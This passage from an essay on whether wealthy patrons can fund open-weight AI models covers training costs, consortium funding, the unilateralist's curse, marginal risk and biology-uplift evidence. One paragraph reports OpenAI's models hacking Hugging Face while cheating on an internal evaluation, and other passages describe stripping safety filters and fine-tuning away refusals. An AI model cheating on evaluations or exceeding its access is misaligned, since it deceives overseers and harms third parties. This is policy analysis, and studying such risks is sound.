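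Artzi wrote four days after the date on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that appeared while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. Forlini doubts that they signed mainly on principle. She points out that Replit, a coding company that builds on other firms' models, gets cheaper ones, and that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer.

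Konwinski and Brooks also have industry ties. Databricks and Perplexity both signed the letter, and Konwinski is also behind Laude Ventures, a venture capital firm whose start-ups probably gain from cheap open models. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which released the open image generator Stable Diffusion, according to the AI Frontiers profile *Ben Brooks*.

A commercial motive is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. Commercial motives also don't neatly predict who signed. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell closed models, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline.

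Anthropic's response supports the letter's economic claims more strongly than the signatures do, because Anthropic competes with open models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He disputes the letter's security claims, and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

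Artzi's question about who will pay is harder to answer. Volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their own time, but training a model takes expensive chips and energy. If open developers rely on distillation, he notes, they are "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". The signatories ask policymakers to expand access to compute and invest in shared datasets, but pledge no money themselves. Brooks expects only firms with other lucrative businesses to share frontier models, and perhaps only for a time.

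Patrons could matter most when companies stop publishing, because a patron with no product to protect has no commercial reason to stop. But each patron's commercial interests have to be checked separately, since one who owns an AI company may have a commercial reason to stop too.

### What would change a supporter's mind?

Brooks says he would accept specific and compelling evidence of harm, and he wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement is now out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Supporters of openness can cite the same incident, since OpenAI keeps its best models closed. A serious attack that depended on a published model, and that access controls would have stopped, would count more clearly against Brooks.

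He also concedes that if progress depends more on scale than on clever methods, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models. Evidence that scale matters more would undercut the idea that modest sums can achieve a lot, even if open models never hurt anyone.

Konwinski names no such evidence in his essay, but his claims suggest some. If patrons fund open research for several years and it produces little that the large laboratories hadn't already found, scarcity is not the advantage he hopes for. If it produces good methods but the laboratories gain more from them than anyone else, patrons may be subsidising the companies they want to counterbalance. And if companies like Moonshot keep publishing models close to the frontier regardless of what patrons do, AI may well become less concentrated, but patrons will deserve little of the credit.

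Even if all of this happened, someone could keep funding open research because they object on principle to a few companies deciding who may work on AI, but they would have to stop claiming that the funding makes AI less concentrated.

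## The view that the largest spenders keep the lead

People who think the largest spenders will keep their lead usually accept that a patron can train a good model. But they say a patron can afford last year's model, not this year's, and has to pay again each year just to stay a year behind.

A rough calculation shows how fast that payment grows. Suppose a frontier run costs $300 million today, frontier runs get 3.5 times more expensive each year, and the price of matching a given model falls 4.23-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration. Last year's best run then cost about $86 million, and a patron can match it now for about $20 million:

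cost of staying one year behind = cost of today's frontier run ÷ (3.5 × 4.23)

Staying one year behind the frontier costs $71 million next year and about $250 million the year after. If frontier costs grow only 2.4× a year, it costs about $30 million this year, $71 million next year and $170 million the year after. These figures cover only final training runs, which are usually the smaller part of development cost.

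Commercial laboratories also have to keep replacing their models, but their customers pay for the replacements. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison that laboratories have only the few months after a release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A patron who gives a model away earns nothing in those months and has to pay for the next model from the same fortune.

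### What the leaders have besides bigger training runs

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), notes in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that most of the compute behind a leading model goes to research and development, and that each generation needs new experiments. He thinks developers can share this cost where all the leading laboratories publish their work, as in China. A patron working alone among competitors who keep their methods secret has to pay for more of the experiments.

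Staff are scarce too. Konwinski concedes that many of the most talented researchers are gathering in a few closed laboratories. Lambert's April 2026 Interconnects essay, *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, describes prominent departures from both Ai2 and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each departure probably hurts a small team more.

The leaders also have data that others cannot download. Lambert mentions Anthropic's billion-dollar data budgets in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, writes in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that whoever runs a model for customers collects data that improves the next one. A patron who publishes weights collects little of this data, because users run the model on machines the patron doesn't control.

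A patron who wants to offer a service needs far more compute. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In a March 2026 conversation with Ball, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Lambert guesses that running a model of two trillion parameters might cost $100,000 a day.

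In that conversation, both men expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, because advantages in compute, data and talent compound. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that established companies can use their control of computing, data, models and distribution to keep challengers out of the market.

The evidence from 2026 fits this view only partly. In March, Lambert was puzzled that American laboratories had only slightly better models than Chinese ones despite spending perhaps ten times as much. By July he thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and warned that each month now brings more progress than before.

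Spending also doesn't determine who leads. West (2026) testified to the US Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Lambert's July ranking put Moonshot's K3 third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of the best models from Google and Meta, although Moonshot had raised far less money than any of these competitors. Meta was selling computing capacity to Anthropic because customers wanted Anthropic's models.

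A company can come close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders, at least while it is following them. Lambert thinks this is partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method. But Moonshot is still well funded, so its success is weak evidence of what a patron could do with $5 million.

### Who could pay for open models near the frontier?

In the RAND research paper *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) ask who would pay for training if the most advanced models keep needing exponentially more electricity and chips. They set out a framework of plausible scenarios for training general-purpose models, focusing on who pays in each. The framework is meant to help governments and private funders decide when each kind of funding is appropriate.

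Some people think governments have to coordinate national and global resources, because massive investment could bring world-changing gains and give large advantages to whoever moves first. Others think the private sector may well raise the money itself.

A patron who arrives a year late gets no first-mover advantage, and one who gives the model away collects little of the economic return. Patrons are therefore unlikely to pay for frontier models, although they could still pay for cheaper models behind the frontier.

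The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert is involved in, estimated in August 2025 that a laboratory would need at least 10,000 H100-class chips to compete for the lead in open models. That is enough to run experiments quickly alongside a large training run, and the campaign recommended building several such clusters. Top models typically come from teams of fifty to a few hundred people. The campaign warned against splitting the chips among many small projects, because none would have enough to build a leading model. It also said the widely cited $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, was misleading about what such models take to develop.

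The ATOM Project gives no total in dollars, but at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s around the clock costs about $240 million a year, before salaries and data. Konwinski's $100 million would cover five months of that rent. Lambert says Ai2 has a budget of around $100 million and can train "decent" models with it.

The estimate is probably too low now, because it was based on a leading model needing 100 billion to somewhat over 600 billion parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

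In the March conversation, Lambert said that getting the money for another Ai2 would mostly mean "befriending a billionaire". He also suggested a slower alternative, funding from many companies. By April he was arguing that such a consortium is the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier.

He argues roughly that as the cost of a competitive model rises from millions to billions of dollars, a company gives up more by publishing its best one. He therefore expects companies to publish smaller models for special purposes and keep the best closed. He says nonprofits are already dropping out of training at the largest scale, while more businesses are coming to depend on open models and will want a secure supply. He thinks many of these businesses would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough others joined, in exchange for early access or a say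 in decisions such as the model's size.

For now, much of the American effort on open models depends on Nvidia, which is reportedly spending $26 billion on them, according to Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. Lambert gives several reasons why Nvidia might pull back. Its models might compete too well with its biggest customers, those customers might design their own chips and cut into its profits, or Nvidia might build a model so good that it prefers to keep it private.

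Lambert's instinct is that his own proposal will fail. Training a model takes intense focus, which a consortium that tries to please every member may lack. He still thinks economic pressure will eventually force companies to try the idea.

Lambert also expected Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot to be the first to face pressure to close their models. Three months later Moonshot announced K3, and Alibaba, which had stopped publishing its best models earlier in the year, promised to release the weights of a new flagship. Companies seem willing to publish strong models for longer than his argument suggests, though this doesn't refute him, because he was writing about the coming years.

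Many patrons could afford to join a consortium. If fifty members split the cost of a $2 billion model equally, each would pay $40 million. But no single member could decide what the group builds or when it publishes, so a patron who joined would lose much of the freedom that distinguishes patrons from other funders.

### Could free models cut off the money for frontier training?

The day after K3's unveiling, Ball argued that if open models get close to the frontier, they may reduce the revenue that pays for frontier models. onusoz (2026) reproduced his post in full. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further investment in AI infrastructure. He thinks one probable result is "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure.

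The argument depends on what a laboratory can charge. If a free model does a job nearly as well, customers will pay only for the difference. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Lower margins leave less profit for the next training run, and investors who expect lower margins put in less money. If private funding then doesn't cover the cost of the next model, only a state can pay for it.

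Ball says that while he was in government, people lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away. He now works for a company that sells closed models.

Lambert, who has spent years building open models, accepts the first half of Ball's argument, that open models reduce the leaders' profits and make fundraising harder. He expects this to slow progress towards the most powerful systems, but he doesn't think the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the most valuable companies in the world. He also thinks some slowing would be good, because it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities.

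In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) disputes both halves of Ball's position. He argues that private developers often supply things that anyone can use for free. His example is Linux, a free operating system that became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, while companies earned their money on other products built around it. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's position, because customers will keep paying for the frontier if it stays valuable, and if they stop, they have judged that it isn't worth the price.

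The Linux comparison is weaker than it looks, because training a frontier model costs vastly more than writing and distributing software. Lambert similarly points out that no company has ever given away a product that cost a trillion dollars in order to sell another. Ball's position is not really contradictory, because a model could be extremely valuable to its users and still fail to earn back its cost if a free rival arrived within a few months.

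Thompson makes a stronger objection. Publishing the weights removes the cost of developing a model, but somebody still has to pay to run it. K3's output costs $15 per million tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 reportedly uses many more tokens per task, which could cancel the saving. He expects the leaders to survive lower prices by selling much more.

Events so far favour Stout and Thompson over Ball. Investors had a similar scare when DeepSeek's cheap models appeared in early 2025. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have greatly increased their revenues, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, and the largest technology companies have invested more, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. But the danger remains, because OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the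 venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, and a change of mind among fairly few investors could matter a lot.

Some people would welcome the outcome Ball fears. The position paper *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues for public funding of open AI because training and running models costs so much. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that public ownership could make the most important models open and answerable to voters.

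States may also step in for other reasons. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies and government contracts. For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a US government-led project will build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The forecast gives Ball only weak support, since a government might start such a project for military reasons even if private money were plentiful.

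Patrons add little to this threat unless the models they fund come close to the frontier. A model two or three years old takes away only the cheapest business, while a model like K3 competes for customers who would otherwise pay frontier prices.

### Does a patron need to be close?

Even if the largest spenders keep the lead, a patron who spends less can still matter. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that most of the economic and strategic value of AI will come from adapting models and putting them to use. Lambert doesn't think open models will ever catch up with closed ones, but he told Turing Post that open models will drive the next ten years of AI research.

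In late 2024 researchers introduced gated delta networks, which build on earlier academic work and handle long texts with less computation. Ai2 used a version in its Olmo Hybrid model, and by mid-2026 K3 contained a closely related design. A modest research budget can evidently influence models that cost far more, although a large developer also benefited in this case.

Many uses also reach a point where a better model adds little. Ball himself suspects that much consumer use of AI is "glorified Google search", and he isn't sure how much better models can get at that. The open letter that Microsoft and other companies signed likewise urges businesses to save frontier models for frontier problems.

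Thompson answers that the leaders may win these markets too, because customers choose on price once several models are good enough. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $100, the next makes $50, and the third makes nothing and can't recover what it spent on development. Leading laboratories have served each level of ability for months before anyone else, so they have had longer to cut the cost of serving it.

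This is a serious problem for a patron who wants to sell access. It matters less to one who publishes the weights and doesn't need a profit, because any efficient company can then run the model and compete with the leaders on price.

The last reply is that a lag of a few months is short enough, which is probably true for a school or a small business. But the lag of three to six months applies to companies like Moonshot. In the earlier illustration, a patron with $5 million waited almost three years to match a $300 million run. Patrons can shorten the wait by building on weights that companies like Moonshot publish, but then they depend on those companies continuing to publish.

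A short lag also helps people who are not supposed to have the capability. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how falling costs make a capability worth acquiring for more and more people, including those governments are trying to keep it from.

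## The view that one patron's release can endanger everyone

The worry is that even if the largest spenders keep their lead, a patron could afford a model that is perhaps years behind the frontier but good enough to help someone do great harm. A patron who publishes such a model can't take it back. If several people could each train or buy one, the least cautious of them determines whether one gets released.

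### Nobody can recall a published model

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, set out an early and detailed version of this argument. They think that open release has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, but that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer spot misuse or fix a fault for everyone at once. Users can run the model without its safety filters, or fine-tune it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. With Stable Diffusion, they could remove the safety filter by deleting one line of code.

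Safety updates don't solve this. People usually want updates to ordinary software, which protect them, but an update that makes a model safer often removes something it could do, so the users who most worry the developer have a reason to keep the old version. Researchers have also used open models to find prompts that defeat the safeguards of closed ones, so one developer's release can weaken another's precautions.

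The cost of running a large model offers only limited protection against misuse, since a malicious user may need only a few good answers. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the chips to run it for about $4 an hour.

The danger can also grow after release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns of a "capability overhang", in which later improvements bring out abilities that nobody saw in the original safety tests. Early in 2025, researchers showed that about 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing model to reason at length before answering. Anyone with a copy of a strong model from mid-2024 could then try this method, which did not exist when the developer tested the model. Even if a patron tests carefully and finds nothing alarming, the tests cover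 only what the model can do with present methods. There is presumably some limit, since later training can't bring out much from a model that learned little in pretraining, but nobody knows where it is.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for further evaluation, which would help people prepare but wouldn't remove copies already released. Keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data is a more promising precaution. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, some evidence suggests that this prevents misuse more robustly than training a finished model to refuse, though all such techniques remain immature. Only a patron who pretrains a model can take this precaution, because one who fine-tunes somebody else's model has to accept whatever data went into it.

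### Many judges, one decision

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a precise form to the idea that the least cautious person decides. Suppose N people can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous model. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error, and the errors are independent of each other. If the step is in fact harmful, so that V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly approves of it is:

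p = 1 − F(−V)

F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one person acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In this model, the group's action depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even though nobody is selfish, reckless or optimistic by temperament. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

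Suppose p is 5%, so that 19 people in 20 would correctly see that a release is a bad idea. The middle column below gives the chance that somebody releases the model anyway. The last column gives the same chance if, half the time, everyone relies on the same safety test and reaches the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge independently.

| People able to release | Independent judgements | One shared judgement half the time |
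|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 49% |

Real judgements are surely correlated to some extent. Developers read the same research and hire from the same laboratories. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the 2013 working paper that preceded the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note that real actors are likely to have overlapping information. The 92% is therefore too high for any realistic group of fifty. But fifty people would have to share a single judgement about 94% of the time to bring the chance of a release below 10%.

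Repeated judgements raise the risk just as extra people do. Five people who each judge four dangerous models make 20 judgements, which gives a 64% chance of at least one bad release. Cheaper training also adds people, but N should include only those who would actually acquire a model and publish it if they thought it safe, probably far fewer people than could pay for one.

One more patron may add little risk. If five companies can already release a model of some ability and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it, a sixth party who is equally careful raises the total chance from 23% to 26%. A sixth party with a 50% chance of misjudging it raises the total to 61%. The main concern about patrons should therefore be whether they are less careful than companies, and their number should be secondary. There is some reason to think a few will be less careful, since a patron needs no approval from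 a board, customers or a safety team. But a patron has less money at stake in being first to market, which should make waiting easier.

The curse can also block useful projects. If a project needs the consent of five people, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one will block it 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. The consortium that Lambert proposes for open models could have this problem if every member had a veto over releases. A lone patron who holds the only copy of a useful model can also withhold it by mistake. This error is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the patron may reconsider or somebody else may build a similar model. But the delay could do harm if the model would have helped people defend themselves.

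### How should a patron hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the group's bias. The paper describes several ways to do this.

The obvious remedy is for everyone able to release a model to share their evidence and reasoning, which will resolve some disagreements. But this takes time, they may not know of each other, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. A patron who found that a model gave unusually good help with weapons, for example, would have to be careful about whom to tell.

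A patron can allow for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. The patron's decision matters only if nobody else would release the model, so it makes sense to consider what it would mean if everyone else had looked and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the estimated value should be before someone acts, in a simple case where the values of possible projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. However, if everyone holds back because everyone else is holding back, their restraint gives no information about the value of a release. Companies also keep models closed for commercial reasons, which gives a patron a fair excuse for ignoring their example, though perhaps too easy a one.

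The third approach is to keep one's own opinion but let a group or an institution decide. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of error, a majority vote will in theory be wrong only about 0.1% of the time, while the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts alone is 23%. If all five rely on the same test, and it is wrong 5% of the time, both figures become 5%. Correlated errors therefore make unilateral action less dangerous and reduce the benefit of voting.

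It is also hard to say who should vote. People who thought a dangerous model was a bad idea may never have built one, so a vote limited to those able to release one could leave them out. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone the decision affects, but they don't settle the question.

A patron who wants to defer to existing rules will find few of them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested a planned open model against its own internal framework and then delayed it over safety concerns, but a patron would have to adopt such a standard voluntarily. Deferring to national law can also shift the problem from patrons to countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

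The 2013 paper raises another objection, which should appeal to supporters of patronage. A norm of conformity helps already powerful groups coordinate. If only a few large companies can release a model, asking patrons to follow the majority means asking them to follow those companies, and gives them a moral duty to accept the gatekeeping that Konwinski dislikes.

In defense of unilateral action, the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied their contemporaries have done much more good than harm, and that a general norm of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may support this view, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether that exception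 should cover capable models.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, has a more useful way to tell the cases apart. He accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the curse in many areas. For example, a drug researcher can pass on a doubtful molecule because later tests exist to catch bad ones. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to be all three. There is also no later stage at which somebody else can stop a published model. This seems right to me only for models that could cause a disaster, and most models a patron might fund could not.

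### Compared with what?

A common reply is that a release should count as dangerous only if it lets people do harm they couldn't do already. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement on this standard, known as marginal risk. Marginal risk is how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies.

In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so by the marginal standard, publishing gpt-oss-120b added little risk.

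How much danger a release adds depends heavily on which models it is compared with. In July 2026 two government testing bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models reached 28.5, and the best earlier open model reached 11. K3 therefore adds a good deal to what was already free to download, though nothing beyond the closed frontier. The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks.

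According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, it is too late to keep the ability to carry out cyberattacks out of the wrong hands, because freely available models are already very useful for them. This weakens the case against a patron who publishes an equally capable model, but not against one who publishes a more capable model.

The standard also has a weakness when many developers apply it in turn. If each of ten releases adds 10% to some risk, and each developer compares its model only with the one before, no single release looks serious, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. The first person to publish at a new level of ability causes most of the harm, and everyone after can truthfully say that their own release made little difference.

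Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the comparison separately for each group of users. A state or a large criminal organisation may be able to steal a model, distil one or use a foreign equivalent, so withholding a model delays it only a little. A hospital or a volunteer software maintainer may have no such route. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the model is worth q to it, the ability that release adds by year t is:

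added ability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for finding substitutes are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, so release helps defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the figures are 82% and 22%, and release mainly helps attackers. Casual wrongdoers have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full value of the model in both cases.

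Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before release in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted release in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they don't show how often release is wise. They do suggest that neither always publishing nor never publishing is a sensible rule for a patron.

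Hardly anyone has the measurements this approach needs for the models of late 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the extra risk from open models remains unclear.

### Do models make novices dangerous?

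The best evidence that the fear is exaggerated comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model work with viruses. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best language models of the time, with some of the safeguards switched off. The others had only the internet.

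Four of the 77 people who had language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, more than any single model.

But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On average, people with models also reached more of the intermediate steps in almost every case. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial boost.

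They warn against treating the result as a worst case. Real misuse would be harder in one respect, because it requires obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out. But the trial tested only beginners, who had four hours of training in how to use the models, and people with some expertise might gain more. The models were from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable and can do far more work on their own.

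That last limitation matters less for patrons than for the leading companies. A patron who trains from scratch on a modest budget will often be a year or more behind the frontier, so the models in the trial are a fairly good stand-in for what such a patron could publish now. The result is weakly reassuring about that patron, but it provides little evidence about a patron who starts from the strongest published weights, or about what any patron will be able to afford in 2028.

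### Does release arm the defenders?

Supporters of open models also argue that good people will use them to find and fix weaknesses before bad people exploit them. Open-source software has mostly worked this way. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, explain that this is because attackers could often have found a software flaw anyway, programmers can usually write a complete fix, and automatic updates deliver the fix to everyone.

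They doubt that AI has the same advantages. Developers don't fully understand why models misbehave, so their fixes are partial, and those fixes don't reach copies that others have modified. Addressing some kinds of misuse also requires changes in society rather than in software. Their conclusion is tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses.

In computer security the defenders' argument still looks fairly strong, though the gap between open and closed models now offers less protection. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British institute's finding that the gap in cyber ability shrank during 2026. In biology the argument looks weak. Amodei, in Anthropic's July 2026 statement, worries that an attacker might move quickly while a defence against a new disease takes years even in the best case. He wants both open and closed models tested before release to settle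 such questions.

A patron's lag behind the frontier gives defenders some time, because they can use the best closed models before anyone publishes an equivalent. Commey's model shows when this helps. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, the chance that defenders finish first, within a window of τ years, is:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

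With Commey's baseline rates (2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers), a one-year window works about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers fast (4), it works 11% of the time, and a longer window would do no better because attackers will usually have found another route. A patron who is three years behind therefore gives software maintainers a good deal of time to make repairs. People preparing for a new disease might need all three years, and they can't start on a specific vaccine until they know what the disease is.

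## What capable models have actually cost

Developers of open models have published training costs as low as $48 and as high as $20 million. The figures are hard to compare because some cover only the chips in the final training run, while others also cover salaries, data and earlier models. A patron who budgets only for the final run could run out of money long before the model is finished.

### The $48 model

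The lowest figure comes from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a free program that trains a small chatbot from scratch on eight rented H100 chips. Its author, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, wrote in January 2026 that it could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours of training, for $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour.

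By March, training took two hours and cost $48, mostly because Karpathy and a contributor switched to a better training dataset that NVIDIA had published. Using spare cloud capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice, would cut the price to about $15. Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly rate.

The run uses about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/1,400 of EngGPT2's total. Karpathy says talking to the resulting model is like talking to a kindergartener.

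### A useful small model on gaming cards

In August 2026, a team at Tsinghua University published Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using RTX 5090s, graphics cards that NVIDIA sells mainly for computer games. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the peak speed of an H200, a data-centre chip, and less than a quarter of its memory. But *Puro-2B* puts the cost of an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour, against $4.00 for an H200, so a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much arithmetic on the RTX 5090.

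The team had to do some engineering to use that arithmetic. NVIDIA's software stops these cards from exchanging data directly, so data has to pass through the host computer's memory. The team installed a modified driver that removes this restriction, raising the speed between cards in one machine from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes a second. They made a similar change for traffic between machines, but say that NVIDIA's licence terms prevent them from publishing it. They also divided the model among the cards in a way that needs little communication. Utilisation reached about 73% in the first phase, on 24 cards, far higher than in most large runs. It fell to about 59% in the second phase, on 96 cards, because the cards spent more time waiting for each other.

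The team also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which made training about 1.34 times as fast for the same quality. A newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of text) cut the computing needed by about 16%. The largest saving in training itself came from the order of the data. In the second phase, the model was trained on the better-rated text last, and the team averaged six late snapshots of the weights into the final model. With shuffled data and no averaging, the same result would have cost an estimated $16,550 instead of $6,890.

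The team trained cheaper versions too, all continuing from the same first phase, and fitted a formula to their scores that they call the Puro Cost Scaling Law:

P = a + b × log2(C − C1)

P is the average score on 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge. C is the total cost, C1 is the cost of the first phase (about $1,840), and a and b are constants. Doubling the spending on the second phase therefore always adds the same number of points, roughly 0.9 judging by the published scores.

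For about $4,400, the recipe produces a model that matches Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. The Tsinghua model averages 55.5 and Qwen2-1.5B averages 55.1, though the Tsinghua model is somewhat larger and is weaker in mathematics and coding. Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 model from Meta that would cost over $1.5 million to retrain by the same accounting, averages 52.2.

The $6,890 version scores 57.8, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, Alibaba's next release, scores 60.7. Closing that three-point gap with shuffled data would cost well over $100,000 if the law held that far. The team tested the law only up to about $6,900 and presents it as a description of their own recipe.

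The team calculated its hourly price by spreading the cost of its machines and electricity over five years, because NVIDIA's licence terms keep RTX 5090s out of most public rental services and there was no market rate to use. On this basis, eight cards cost about $1,760 a month, so the 96 cards used in the second phase cost roughly $1.3 million over five years. The run costs $6,890 only if the machines stay busy for the rest of the five years. On H100s at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the same work would cost about $13,000 at equal utilisation. Yanfu Investments, an investment firm, donated computing for the project.

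### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known figure in this debate, $5.576 million to train the model. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training on longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and says the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

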